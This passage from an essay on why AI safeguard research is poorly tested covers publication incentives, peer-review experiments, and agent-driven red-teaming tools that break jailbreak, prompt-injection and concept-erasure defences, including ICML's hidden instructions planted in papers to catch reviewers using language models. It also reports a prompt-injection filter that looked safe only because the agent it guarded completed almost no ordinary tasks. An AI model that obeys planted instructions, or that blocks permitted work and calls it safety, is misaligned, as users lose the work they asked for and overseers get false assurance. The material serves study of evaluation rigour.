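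In the paper's illustrative numbers, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, while proxy reviewers do the reverse. If y is the share of reviews done by proxy, an author who aims for acceptance gains an extra

−0.1 + 0.4y

This is positive when more than a quarter of reviews are done by proxy. If x is the share of authors who aim for acceptance, a reviewer gains an extra −0.2 + 0.4x by taking shortcuts, which is positive when x is more than one half.

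With these numbers, the community almost always ends up in one of two stable states. Either authors explore and reviewers assess papers carefully, or authors aim for acceptance and reviewers take shortcuts. If the shares of authors aiming for acceptance and reviewers taking shortcuts both start above their thresholds, the community moves to the second state, where nobody gains by switching alone. An author who switches to exploratory work faces reviewers who undervalue it, and a reviewer who switches to careful assessment does extra work for too little benefit.

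Conferences accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts can't distinguish them. The scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39 in the state with shortcuts, but only because Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted paper is worth 1 if it was exploratory and 0.6 if it was acceptance-oriented. When they raised the value of acceptance-oriented papers to 1.2, the state with shortcuts produced more value. Their main finding, that a community can get stuck in either state, does not imply that one must be worse.

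A community that has settled into taking shortcuts needs a large change to escape. With these numbers, independent careful checks guarantee recovery from any mixed starting point only if they cover more than three-quarters of submissions. A temporary reward for careful reviewing can also work, but the community returns to shortcuts if the reward ends too soon.

Careful reviewing may not be enough to discourage weak papers if they are quick to produce. Suppose authors can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time it takes to write one exploratory paper. Under careful review, they gain 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70 from the two acceptance-oriented papers and 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 from the exploratory one, so they would choose acceptance-oriented work even if every reviewer were careful. The lab with static tests had a similar advantage because it finished four projects in the time the careful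 lab took to finish three.

The model fits research on safeguards only loosely. Exploratory research differs from careful testing, and a thorough attack on a conventional method could count as either strategy. Liu and colleagues did not fit the model's numbers to data, and they warn that it can't show where a real conference stands. The feedback could also weaken or reverse, for instance if new tools made careful checking quicker.

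### Reputation, attack papers and scarce computers

All these models simplify what researchers want. Smaldino and McElreath believe that many, perhaps most, scientists are "truly driven to discover truth about the world". They also say that the quality of a researcher's work and the respect of colleagues affect careers, and that in some fields this may be enough to offset the pressure to publish more. In the worked example, a lab that got 0.9 papers from careful testing might willingly give up the other 0.1 to avoid publishing something false, but would find this much harder if careful testing left it with 0.3. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, however, good intentions don't stop the process, because every lab is already honest and the less productive ones still have fewer successors.

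Researchers can also earn credit by breaking safeguards, which the worked example leaves out. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on an expert workshop, that the number of successful attack strategies has "exploded". This suggests that attack papers are worth writing, though it isn't direct evidence about careers. The report also describes incentives for researchers in universities, industry and government to chase small gains in summary scores.

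Credit for attacks may do little to improve designers' own tests. An attack on a well-known safeguard makes a good paper, but an attack on a designer's own unpublished method mainly ruins the project. A successful attack is also easier to verify than a failed one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, attacking other people's work is a measurable task, unlike testing one's own. Designers might then test lightly and leave the rest to attackers. This would be a reasonable division of labour if attackers examined most safeguards before anyone relied on them.

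Some labs may have no real choice between the two kinds of test. A small university group may lack the computing power for long retraining attacks, or anyone who can design an adaptive one. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that large labs can divide the work among many people and machines while smaller ones can't, and that reviewers often treat scale as a sign of depth. Changing the rewards would not give a small group the computers or skills it lacks. But a shortage of resources can't explain why researchers omit tests that need little computing power or skill, such as putting two questions in one prompt.

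The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If resources were the main obstacle, rich labs should test their safeguards much better than poor labs do. If rewards were the main cause, rich labs might use their extra computing power for more projects and test each one just as lightly. Both explanations could be true, or tests could be weak only because the problem is hard.

The models therefore show that publication incentives could cause the pattern, but not that they do. In the worked example, the result depends most on how often conferences accept papers on safeguards with strong tests, papers on safeguards with weak tests, and honest reports of failure. Researchers could measure all three rates.

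## What data on peer review show about these incentives

Nobody appears to have measured any of those three rates for papers on safeguards. Conferences publish how many papers they receive and accept, and organizers have run large experiments on reviewing, but neither the counts nor the experiments sorted papers by how well the authors had tested their methods. The evidence on reviewers' preferences comes from smaller studies, mostly of other kinds of research.

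### The scale of the competition

The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Five years earlier, it had received 9,467 submissions. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions for its 2026 conference, or 26.6% (ICML, 2026).

ICLR (2026) reports a similar acceptance rate for its 2026 conference, 27.4%, or 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after bad reviews, and the conference rejected several hundred for breaking its rules. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the acceptance rate was 39%.

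Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 in a social media post. This figure is provisional because the conference doesn't seem to have published a count. The post includes a screenshot in which another researcher says that the 2027 conference received more submissions than all earlier ones combined. The table in the screenshot ends with 55,972 for 2026, which is nearly three times ICLR's own count for that year but close to the total for all years through 2026. A public dataset has 36,113 papers for 2017 to 2025, and adding ICLR's count for 2026 gives 55,638. If the table shows a running total, the figure of 60,000 is consistent with the claim that 2027 exceeded all earlier years combined.

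Submissions can rise without authors choosing quantity over quality, because more people work in the field and a rejected paper is counted again when it is submitted to the next conference. In explaining its rules for 2027, ICLR says that much of the growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. It also says that many established researchers now feel pressure to use these tools to produce far more papers.

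ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to its 2026 conference, and many of these authors had acceptance rates well below the average. The strategy can still work, since someone who submits 24 papers and gets 15% of them accepted has three or four publications, which is more than most people could write carefully in a year.

### Two committees for the same paper

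In 2014 the NeurIPS organizers had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. Authors replied to each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it. The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment with more papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as program chairs, analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) covers the second.

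| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 39% | 35% |
| Chance of acceptance if the other committee accepted | 51% | 49% |
| Chance of acceptance if the other committee rejected | 18% | 15% |

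The committees did better than chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 40 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true value is between 38% and a little over 60%. The larger 2021 experiment produced almost the same figure.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

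y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the score that reviewer j gives paper i. The term f_i is the part that the paper's reviewers agree on, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. Some of that is expected, because reviewers judge novelty as well as correctness.

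This noise weakens the reward for writing a better paper. Suppose a careful paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a quick one 15%, roughly the chances in the last rows of the table. If an author can write four quick papers in the time one careful paper takes, the quick papers bring an average of 0.6 acceptances and the careful one 0.5. Perfectly reliable committees that valued careful work would accept the careful paper and none of the quick ones. For a student who needs a single acceptance to graduate, the two plans are about equal, since at least one of the four quick papers would be accepted 48% of the time if the decisions were independent.

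These numbers hold only if reviewers can recognise careful testing and prefer it, which neither experiment examined. If reviewers can't tell careful testing from less careful testing, each paper has the same chance of acceptance, and a researcher who writes four has a large advantage.

Authors can also resubmit rejected papers, which helps good papers that were unlucky in review but also gives weak papers more chances of acceptance. Cortes and Lawrence looked for the 1,264 papers that were not presented in 2014 and found 427 of them, about a third, in other venues. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* describes a more recent paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best paper award at ICLR the next year, although its main contributions had hardly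 changed.

Consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Two committees would also not disagree about a missing adaptive attack if neither noticed it was missing.

It is uncertain whether reviewing has become noisier. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) simulated decisions at ICLR and found that their reproducibility fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used a different method and extended the period to 2025. It estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, and found no robust trend. Huang attributes part of the instability in 2020 to the coarser scoring scale ICLR used that year. Huang's method somewhat underestimated the disagreement found in the 2021 experiment.

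A stable rate is not evidence that reviewers have kept up their standards as the number of papers has grown, because reviewers who take the shortcuts in Liu and colleagues' model might agree more often than reviewers who each think hard about a paper.

### The ICML 2026 trial

In 2026, ICML ran its own experiment on reviewers' use of large language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a conservative policy that banned the models with a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the work.

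Authors had agreed to the permissive policy for 16,877 papers. The organizers moved a random tenth of these papers to the conservative policy. They accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. In a separate comparison, the organizers randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were willing to follow either. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The clearest difference was that reviews under the permissive policy were longer, by about 7% in the first comparison.

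Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. A program that detects AI-written text classified only about half of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. The organizers had also hidden instructions in the files they sent to reviewers under the ban, telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its output. They caught 398 reviewers this way who had their own papers at the conference, and ICML rejected 497 submissions as a result.

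The trial therefore measured the effect of a policy, not of the models. The detector found fewer human-written reviews under the permissive policy, so the policies did change behaviour, but the two groups still overlapped a lot. Papers under the permissive policy could also go to reviewers who were under the ban. This overlap could hide a larger effect on scores.

The trial did not test whether reviewers reward rigour, because nobody altered the papers or recorded how rigorous their tests were. The results are consistent with reviewers either valuing strong tests or ignoring them.

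Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that address the question more directly. In one, at a major machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. In the other, at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with text that added no useful information. The second experiment tested judgements of reviews, not of papers, but it shows that experts in the field were swayed by a sign of effort unrelated to quality.

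### What reviewers seem to reward

ICLR's organizers say that reviewers judge both correctness and significance, and that correctness is mostly objective but can take "a huge amount of work to verify". *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that a paper's overall rating correlates most strongly with its contribution score, followed by its soundness score. Soundness therefore seems to count, though a reviewer who likes a paper may give it high marks for everything.

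*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist of reviewers' habits, based on a set of reviews. According to the checklist, reviewers often cite novelty as a reason to accept a paper and lack of novelty as a reason to reject one. They want a clear improvement over the best existing methods and criticize comparisons with outdated or badly tuned ones. When they intend to accept a paper, they tend to present its weaknesses as suggestions for future work. This last habit could matter for safeguards, because testing against an adaptive attack is easy to leave for future work.

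Reviewers may demand better scores only in some fields. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three researchers in natural language processing said reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. Researchers in systems and privacy reported no pressure to top a leaderboard, since their fields judge work by proofs and guarantees. With only three researchers in natural language processing, the interviews are weak evidence of a difference between fields.

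Experts do not always favour new ideas. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that the most novel proposals received lower scores. Reviewers may like a new method most when it comes with familiar experiments, which would favour safeguard papers that follow the usual plan, but nobody has tested this directly.

Reviewers of research on adversarial examples show signs of both credulity and suspicion. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference accepted despite clear signs of a flawed test. It was the second such case at that conference in two years, and correcting one to three lines of code was enough to expose the flaws. The paper argues that bold claims attract reviewers, who are more tempted to accept near-perfect robustness than a marginal gain. This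 is an expert's opinion, and two accepted papers can't show how reviewers treated papers with modest claims.

Eykholt and colleagues, who think reviewers are too suspicious, quote one who still believed a defence was "merely a clever version of gradient masking", which had only made attacks harder to design. Eykholt and colleagues also counted papers on attacks and defences of this kind at two security conferences in 2023, and found 21 on attacks and four on defences. The count doesn't show a bias, because nobody knows how many of each were submitted.

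*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a sample review of a paper on attacks. The reviewer asks for better tests of unlearning, with two more published attacks and a definition of what counts as success against an unlearned model. These requests are sensible, but the reviewer may have been a person or a language model, and one example doesn't show how common such requests are.

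There is better evidence that reviewers favour reproducible work. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) studied a checklist that authors in natural language processing fill in when they submit a paper. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, as were papers that reviewers considered easier to reproduce. Good researchers may both document their work well and have better ideas, so the association doesn't prove that documentation helped. It is still evidence against the view that reviewers punish care, though authors risk much less by reporting an experiment clearly than by running an attack that might ruin their result.

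Reviewers who let language models judge papers for them could change what conferences reward. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that reviews by language models complained especially often about weak comparisons with earlier methods, while human reviewers complained more about computing costs. But complaints don't always lead to rejection. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference with an acceptance rate below 25%. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Newer models may be stricter.

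*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) notes that very few papers have studied incentives for rigour. For safeguard papers, there seems to be no published count of how often reviewers ask for an adaptive attack, and no comparison of acceptance rates for papers with and without one. ICLR publishes its reviews and eventually its rejected papers too, so researchers could sort several years of safeguard papers by the quality of their tests and compare their reviews and acceptance rates. This would supply the missing rates but not explain them, since groups that run better tests may differ in many other ways.

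### Citations after a refutation

Researchers might still test carefully because they fear being refuted later. That fear would be justified if refuted papers lost much of their credit. Citations are the easiest form of credit to count.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce. They estimate that the published failure was associated with an average 14% fall in citations over 14 years, and that the effect grew with time. Retraction has a much stronger effect. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cut citations by more than half in the following years.

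Other studies disagree about whether unreliable papers are cited less. *Pandora's Box* summarises a study of psychology, economics and general science journals which found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, even after the failures became known. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) re-examined the question with a statistical model that lets citation rates change over time. It found that, depending on the field, citations are either unrelated to replication or higher for papers that replicate.

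A 14% citation penalty would probably be too small to change the invented lab's choice between static and adaptive tests. If the lab valued papers only by their citations, it would lose the equivalent of 0.14 papers from a refutation. Even where conferences accept honest reports of failure, static tests would remain the better choice for the lab unless other researchers refuted about nine in ten of the flawed papers. If the penalty were half the citations, as with retraction, refuting a quarter of them would be enough to change the lab's choice. But embarrassment among colleagues may matter more to researchers than citations do, and nobody has measured its effect.

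There seems to be no similar study of refuted machine learning papers. Such a study would be harder to interpret, because researchers cite a broken safeguard for many reasons, such as to use it as a baseline, attack it again or mention it as a warning. A well-known failure could therefore gain citations while losing its reputation, and someone would have to read the citing papers to see why they cite it.

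### An experiment that could separate the causes

Conferences have already randomized parts of peer review, so they could also test whether it rewards rigour. Organizers could prepare three versions of the same paper about a safeguard and assign each reviewer one at random. The first version would report only static tests, with a near-zero attack success rate. The second would add a strong adaptive attack that also fails, and the third would instead add an adaptive attack that succeeds 30% of the time. If the second version scored higher than the first, that would show that reviewers reward better testing. If the third scored lower, the difference would show how much finding and reporting a weakness reduces a paper's score.

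An experiment on authors would take longer. Several months before the deadline, a conference could randomly choose half of the research groups that work on safeguards and require them to include an adaptive test in every safeguard paper they submit. An independent team would then attack all the submitted safeguards, including those in rejected and withdrawn papers, without knowing which groups had faced the requirement. The organizers would compare the two halves by how many safeguards survived, how many papers each group submitted and how many the conference accepted. Assigning whole groups instead of single papers would stop a lab from choosing which of its projects to test properly.

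Requiring a test does not change what authors gain from doing it well. To isolate the effect of rewards, the conference could promise publication to some randomly chosen groups before they knew their results. If those groups tested their safeguards much better than the others, publication incentives would be a cause of weak tests. If not, the difficulty of testing would be the more likely explanation.

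To detect a rise in acceptance from 25% to 35% with the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 330 papers in each arm, and more if some groups submitted several. One conference might not receive enough papers on safeguards, so several might have to cooperate. Authors could also satisfy the requirement with a weak attack, much as ICML's reviewers ignored rules they found inconvenient. The organizers could check for this by planting weaknesses, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with image classifiers.

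## Changes to testing and publishing that could make results last

No conference appears to have announced such an experiment. But researchers have proposed many remedies for weak tests, and organizers have adopted a few. Some of the proposed tests have exposed faults in published safeguards, which is evidence in their favour. The publishing rules are newer, and nobody appears to have measured whether any of them leads authors to test more carefully.

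### Claims that someone could refute

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They argue that some papers need criticism even though they contain nothing definite enough to refute. Their example is InstaHide, a privacy method that came second in a Bell Labs competition. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that its designers called it private without saying what that meant, so nobody could write a paper that broke it.

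The remedy is to tie each claim to a threat model. For the school's drawing app, a refutable claim might be that pupils who can only send prompts, at most 200 a day, will get a gory picture on fewer than 1% of attempts, even if they know how the safeguard works. This takes one sentence to state and mainly makes testing easier, because a vague claim is hard to test well even for someone who is trying. But authors can still run several attacks, see which ones fail, and write a threat model that covers only those. Publishing a dated threat model before the tests would prevent this.

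Rando and colleagues argued that the field's problems have become harder to define and solve, and they want researchers to work on simpler ones. A team could first try to stop a model from producing the word "purple", where everyone agrees on what failure looks like, before it attempts harmful content. In research on image classifiers, an exact definition of success didn't prevent weak tests, but it made disputes easy to settle. Nearly all the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke confirmed the results. A solution to the simple problem may be useless for the real one. For example, a filter that searches for "purple" wouldn't help with gore. Failures on simple problems are more informative, since a method that can't remove one word is unlikely to remove a whole topic.

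### Fair comparisons and fresh questions

Comparing new methods against strong baselines addresses incentives more directly, because authors gain when the methods they compare against do badly. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new optimizer (an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training) that seemed to beat the usual one, but its designers had tuned the usual one badly. The researcher who noticed the mistake reported it only on Twitter and said the community wouldn't value a paper about it.

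Comparisons of attacks have a similar problem, and Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the computing budget or the success rate before comparing anything else. A comparison of safeguards could likewise give each method the same number of tuning trials, as *OpenUnlearning* did. The best evidence for doing so comes from outside safety research, where stronger baselines reversed most of the comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim reran. But equal trials don't guarantee equally skilled tuning, since designers know their own method best. The trials also add up, since a team with five rival methods and 27 trials each would need 135 training runs before testing its own.

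Hidden test questions address another problem, that of methods overfitting to a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues want benchmark maintainers to keep training and test questions separate and to release new test questions regularly, perhaps every quarter. They cite R2D2, a defence that trains a model against one published attack. The trained model withstood similar attacks fairly well but remained vulnerable to one that searches for prompts differently. Qwen3Guard's poor results on newly written prompts are another reason to release new questions.

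Writing hidden test questions takes work, and each new set makes older scores harder to compare. Testing a safeguard inside a company's service also reveals the questions to that company. Hidden questions can catch a filter that has learned a benchmark, but they are still static, so they can't replace an adaptive attack.

Beyer and colleagues also suggest that each benchmark should come in two sizes, a small fixed set for trying out ideas and a full set for a paper's main claims. When every team picks its own 50 questions, the next team has to rerun all the earlier methods to make a fair comparison, so the field does more work overall. To support using a small fixed set, they cite research in which 100 well-chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of a model's score on the more than 15,000 in MMLU. However, they worry that reviewers might come to accept results on the small set as sufficient.

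### Code that still runs

Re-testing is much easier when the original code works, and few people will attack a defence if they have to rebuild it first. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers and narrowed them down to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. They spent a few hours on each but could run the defences from only 46, or 22%. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, and the team stresses that a failure to run doesn't mean a paper was wrong.

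Releasing the finished model's weights also helps, because testers don't have to repeat the training and can be sure they are attacking the right model. O'Brien and colleagues released the weights of their filtered models. NeurIPS still doesn't require authors to share code, though under its handbook, those who submit incomplete code should explain why.

Code that runs during review may not run three years later, and academics get little credit for keeping it working. Beyer and colleagues make the same complaint about shared testing tools, which many researchers avoid because they find them unreliable or too rigid. Publishing weights can also do harm if the safeguard later fails. The added risk is small when the original model is already public, as it usually is in this research, but a company that keeps its model private has good reason not to publish the weights.

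### Who does the testing

Independent testers have no stake in a safeguard's success, and they may notice weaknesses that its designers overlooked. The re-tests of unlearning, erasure and image defences support this, although researchers may have chosen to re-test methods they expected to fail.

According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to look for new faults that defeat eight to thirteen at once. The paper reports that later work showed over thirty peer-reviewed image defences to be ineffective. But there are 211 distinct image defences with public code, and many of the rest have probably never faced a serious outside test.

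Outside testers make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe how researchers who tested an image defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" first concluded that it wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A tester who can publish only by breaking something has a reason to stop checking once the attack seems to work. Paying testers the same fee whatever they find would remove that reason.

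Good testers are also scarce. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which reported the broken defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, recommends including human attackers in a thorough evaluation of a language model defence, but concedes that this makes testing even harder. Automated attacks can be expensive too. By Beyer and colleagues' figures, one popular attack with its usual settings takes 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, or 128 million for a set of 500. Small university groups often can't afford this much computing, so requiring such tests in every paper would favour rich labs even if their safeguards were no better.

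### What AI agents can do

AI agents, language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could reduce these costs. *AutoAdvExBench* tests how well they can attack defences for image classifiers. The agent receives each defence's paper and code and must produce altered pictures that fool the defended classifier. On simplified defences from a self-study course, the best agent succeeded 75% of the time, but only 13% of the time on the original researchers' code. Another agent succeeded 54% of the time on the simplified defences and 21% on the original code. These results are from early 2025 and one of the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so today's agents would probably do much better.

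By March 2026, agents were designing new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents a library of existing attack methods, the methods' past results and a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote new methods that outperformed all 30-plus existing methods in tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents relied heavily on earlier ideas and did significantly worse without the library. The paper argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

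In July 2026, Xue, Chen and colleagues applied agents to image generators in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*. Their system, STACE, reads summaries of earlier research, plans a test, criticizes the plan, runs the test and uses the result to plan the next one. They compared STACE with five other methods on ten concepts that had been erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD. Each method produced 100 pictures per concept. The table shows some of the results.

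| Share of pictures showing the erased concept | Prompts written by GPT-5 | Ring-A-Bell | STACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 52% | 90% | 60% |
| Nudity | 7% | 84% | 67% |
| Violence | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 56% | 90% |
| Picasso's style | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| Mickey Mouse | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| Average of all ten concepts | 12.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

The agents had the highest average. Xue and colleagues print Ring-A-Bell's average as 45.9%, but the ten scores in their table average 48.9%, so the agents led by about two points rather than five. Judging by the individual rows, a designer who ran only Ring-A-Bell would have concluded that Mickey Mouse was gone, and one who ran only STACE would have greatly underestimated how often violence came back. Prompts written by GPT-5, which a hurried author would probably use, missed most of the failures that the other two methods found.

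Xue and colleagues also ran STACE on several erasure methods. They counted a test plan as successful if at least one of its ten pictures showed the erased concept. On average, 68% of plans succeeded against SPM, 57% against UCE and 34% against MACE. Part of MACE's advantage may come from the agents' mistakes, since more than a quarter of the plans for MACE failed to run. Each successful plan cost about 19 cents.

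Automated image checkers tested each picture for the concept, and their false alarms matter more when one flagged picture out of ten is enough for a plan to count as a success. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of pictures, a plan that never brings the concept back still has a 40% chance of counting as a success. False alarms affect the table's figures less because those figures count individual pictures.

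### When an automated test is too weak

An automated attack can also be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection with attacks that adapt to each defence. On one set of tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, these attacks raised the success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against one filter and from 8.2% to 19.1% against another. They had relatively little effect on two other defences, which may be stronger or may need a different attack. The paper also reports how much useful work each defence allowed. The agent completed 46.7% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 1.7% with the second filter, which means much of that filter's apparent safety came from stopping the agent from doing anything.

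Four months later, *APEX* (2026), a paper on a new defence for AI agents, reported trying AutoDojo with a newer model. AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks, so the researchers left it out of their reported adaptive tests and explained why in an appendix. This was better than presenting resistance to a weak attack as proof of robustness. But if reviewers had required AutoDojo by name, the team could have satisfied them with a test that the team itself considered uninformative. For the same reason, the 2019 guidelines warned against following a checklist mindlessly.

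Designers can use agents too, and may adjust a safeguard until a particular agent stops finding faults. They also control how long the agent runs and what it knows about the safeguard. An organizer could instead run the same agents on every submitted safeguard with the same budget, and change the agents each year. This would be fairer to small labs, though a fixed budget may be too small for the hardest cases.

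Nobody appears to have done this for safeguards, but one public event suggests what scale is now possible. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to have coding agents check the claims of papers accepted at the conference, and offered $20 of computing credit to the first 750 who asked. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, about a third of those accepted.

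An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so an agent's verdict is a reason to look more closely but not yet a refutation. Reproducing a result also differs from attacking a safeguard, because an agent can confirm the score on a static test without trying to defeat the method.

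When tests are cheaper, researchers have one less excuse for weak ones, and somebody is more likely to catch a flawed paper. But as in the invented lab, researchers still aren't rewarded for careful testing unless they can also publish what goes wrong.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want machine learning conferences to give critics that opportunity. The conferences have no editorial boards that can withdraw a flawed paper. Critics can post comments on ICLR's public review pages, but few people notice them. A peer-reviewed critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples that it criticizes.

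The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track would follow the conference's normal timetable, probably starting with a pilot. Researchers could criticize other people's papers or their own. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim, helps future research and changes what the field believes. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it discusses. Anonymous review might not always be possible, since the evidence may include public exchanges between the two sides.

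The proposal would let researchers publish their re-tests of earlier results and give authors more reason to avoid errors. Schaeffer and colleagues support it mostly with examples, and they admit that some of their observations rest on anecdotes and personal experience because formal evidence is scarce. They also cite the separate track for datasets and benchmarks that NeurIPS created in 2021, partly because it thought researchers had too little incentive to publish such work.

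Proponents of a conference track for refutations discuss three objections. The first is that important refutations already appear in the main tracks. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism, or even connected to it. The second is that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, including coordinated campaigns against highly cited authors. The third is that refutations can be wrong, as the first version of the one about "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was. To address the last two objections, they rely on strict reviewing and a reply from the original authors.

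Their criteria may not prevent a fourth problem: a track for refutations rewards people for choosing easy targets. Reviewers would consider how influential the criticized work is, so attacking an obscure and careless paper should earn little credit. But then the many safeguards that few people cite would remain unexamined, while a popular one with an obvious flaw would attract many critics. The track would also accept reproducibility studies, but a criterion based on changing the field's beliefs favours an attack that works over an equally careful one that fails, which is the bias towards striking results that the track is meant to correct.

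No major machine learning conference appears to have adopted the proposal. The closest is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS announced that it welcomes failed reproductions as much as successful ones, which avoids part of the bias. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and they don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The track accepted 16 papers for its first year at NeurIPS, while the main track accepts thousands.

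### Room for negative results at NeurIPS

The "Negative Results" contribution type, also new in 2026, is unlikely to suit a lab whose safeguard fails its own tests, because NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines exclude papers that merely observe that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. A paper must explain the failure through deeper analysis, and the result must matter to many people and contradict a common belief. The paper doesn't have to offer a solution.

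After so many broken defences, one more failure would surprise few reviewers. The two example papers that NeurIPS (2026) lists address larger questions. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other challenges the usual explanation of why neural networks work on new data. A study of why a whole family of erasure methods fails might qualify, but a report that a single method fails probably wouldn't.

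Authors also have to choose a paper's type when they submit it and can't change it later. If a reviewer asks for an adaptive attack and it succeeds, the authors can't change their methods paper to a negative-results paper at the same conference. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many negative-results papers it received or accepted.

A re-test of existing safeguards may fit better in the Evaluations & Datasets track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 under another name. In 2026 the organizers widened it to cover audits, stress tests and critical analyses, and NeurIPS tells authors that their work need not "beat a baseline". The track also accepts well-demonstrated failures of AI systems if they bring new insight. For a team that breaks several erasure methods, the track already comes close to what Schaeffer and colleagues want, except that the original papers don't link to the team's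 work. The track is less useful to researchers who designed a method that failed.

### Limits on submissions

Conferences have also begun to limit how many papers each author can submit, which reduces the reward for producing many. ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 submissions, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. ICLR reports that about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author. It rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers.

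In principle, a limit makes each submission more valuable, so authors have more reason to test it properly. But a limit of 20 is too high to have this effect on most people, and the organizers find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many papers. They kept it high to protect junior researchers in large groups, who can't always control how many papers their supervisor joins. The limit wouldn't affect a lab that finishes four projects a year, like the invented one.

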